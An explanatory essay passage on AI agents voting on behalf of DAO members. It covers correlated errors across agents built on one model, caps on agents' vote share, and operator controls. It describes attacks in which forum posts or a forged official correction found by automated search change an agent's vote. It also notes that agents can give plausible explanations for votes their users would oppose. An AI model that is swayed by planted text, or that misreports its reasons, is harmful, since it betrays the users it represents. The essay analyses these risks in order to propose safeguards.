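Whether 95% accuracy is enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 people support a change and 480 oppose it, and that each person's agent has an independent 5% chance of voting the wrong way. The errors mostly cancel out, and the agents produce the right majority more than 99% of the time. But if a misleading sentence in the proposal causes 50 supporters' agents to vote against it, and none of the opponents' agents make errors, the change loses by 470 votes to 530 even though the agents are still 95% accurate.

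In a worse case, all 1,000 agents vote correctly on 19 proposals and misread the twentieth in the same way. Their average accuracy is again 95%, but their vote on the twentieth is unanimous because they share an error. Someone who wants to capture the procedure will try to write a proposal that all the agents misread in the same way.

Agents built on the same model can make very similar decisions. When Rehm gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same ballot five times without extended reasoning, each model gave the same answer every time. Different instructions from users would introduce some variety. Later votes in Event Horizon's pool were divided. Goverland, which displays DAO votes, lists 229 for, 123 against and 32 abstentions on a proposal about council pay, and 317 for and 64 against on a transfer from the treasury. At another DAO, Scroll, Event Horizon reported 160 of 161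 votes in favour of an upgrade. None of these counts shows whether the agents' disagreements matched those of their users.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed personal AI agents that would each vote on one person's behalf. If people could choose the model and keep its instructions on their own devices, no single operator could redirect everyone's vote. But if most people chose the same model, their agents could still make the same mistakes. The model's developer might also gain influence over votes on the safety rules that govern it, because it trains the agents casting those votes.

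### Manipulating an agent and configuring one

Event Horizon feeds forum posts and meeting transcripts directly into its agents, so anyone who can post on the forum can try to influence them. An attacker can also test thousands of wordings on a copy of the same model before publishing one. Human voters can be deceived too, as happened at Tornado Cash, but an attacker can't test wordings on exact copies of them first.

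Rehm tried a small version of this attack, using an automated search for messages that would change Qwen 3.5 Flash's vote on an exile law. The search settled on a forged official correction falsely claiming that fish were fatally scarce. Scarcity also had the largest effect in Rehm's ordinary ballots, raising approval of removal by 50 points. In a separate pilot with four models, threats and rewards for silence had no clear effect on the votes. False information about the situation may therefore be more dangerous than open pressure.

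Whoever configures the agents can steer their votes by giving them a goal, without deceiving them. Capponi and colleagues instructed theirs to choose whichever option would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. That goal may suit a vote on a lending platform, but in a vote on a safety limit it would favour the company that profits from removing the limit. A user who saw only the label "your AI delegate" would have no reason to suspect this bias.

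Event Horizon can also freeze agents and read their conversations with users. It introduced these powers after the incident with fake accounts, and promised to explain any freeze to the DAO and let affected users appeal. The purpose is reasonable, but an operator could also read the conversations to learn how users plan to vote, and freeze opponents' agents before a close vote.

A blockchain records how an agent voted but doesn't prove that the agent followed its user's wishes. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, note that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based program, but current methods cannot verify a language model with 13 billion parameters. Publishing the shared instructions and the reasons for each vote would help outsiders find mistakes. Event Horizon's agents already give reasons, but an agent can give a plausible explanation for a vote that its user would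 have opposed.

A DAO could also require agents to ask their users before voting to loosen a safety limit, and to abstain if they get no answer. Agents could then approve only routine decisions on their own. However, voter apathy would return on the votes that matter most, so the rule is safest where a missed quorum leaves the existing limit in place.

### A cap on the agents' share

Another proposed safeguard is to cap the share of votes that AI agents may cast. Suppose the cap is 20% and people cast 80 votes, so agents can add at most 20. If people vote 45 to 35 for a change and all the agents oppose it, the change loses by 45 to 55. If people vote 51 to 29, the agents can't reverse the result. In general, agents who hold a share *c* of all votes and vote together can overturn any human majority whose lead is smaller than

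*c*/(1 − *c*)

of the votes that people cast. With a 20% cap this is a lead of 25 percentage points. With a 5% cap it is about five.

The number of agent votes the cap allows also depends on human turnout. If people cast 4 million votes, a 20% cap limits agents to 1 million, however many users they represent. This protects attentive people from a mass of automated votes, but it reduces the gain in turnout that justified using agents. The DAO could count only the votes that people cast themselves toward a quorum.

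Enforcing such a cap is difficult because nobody can tell from a blockchain address whether a person or a program controls it. Users could also ask an agent for advice and cast the vote themselves. The cap would then restrict only organisations that openly use agents.

A limit on each operator would be easier to apply where a DAO lends out its own votes. Arbitrum applied one when it cut the votes it lent Event Horizon to 100,000 ARB, about 0.03% of the delegated voting power that Dune had counted. A limit would not prevent correlated errors if several operators used the same model, so a DAO would also need to know which model each one ran. Secret questions like those Sentient uses to recognise copies of Dobby might help to check this, but only if the model's developer cooperated.
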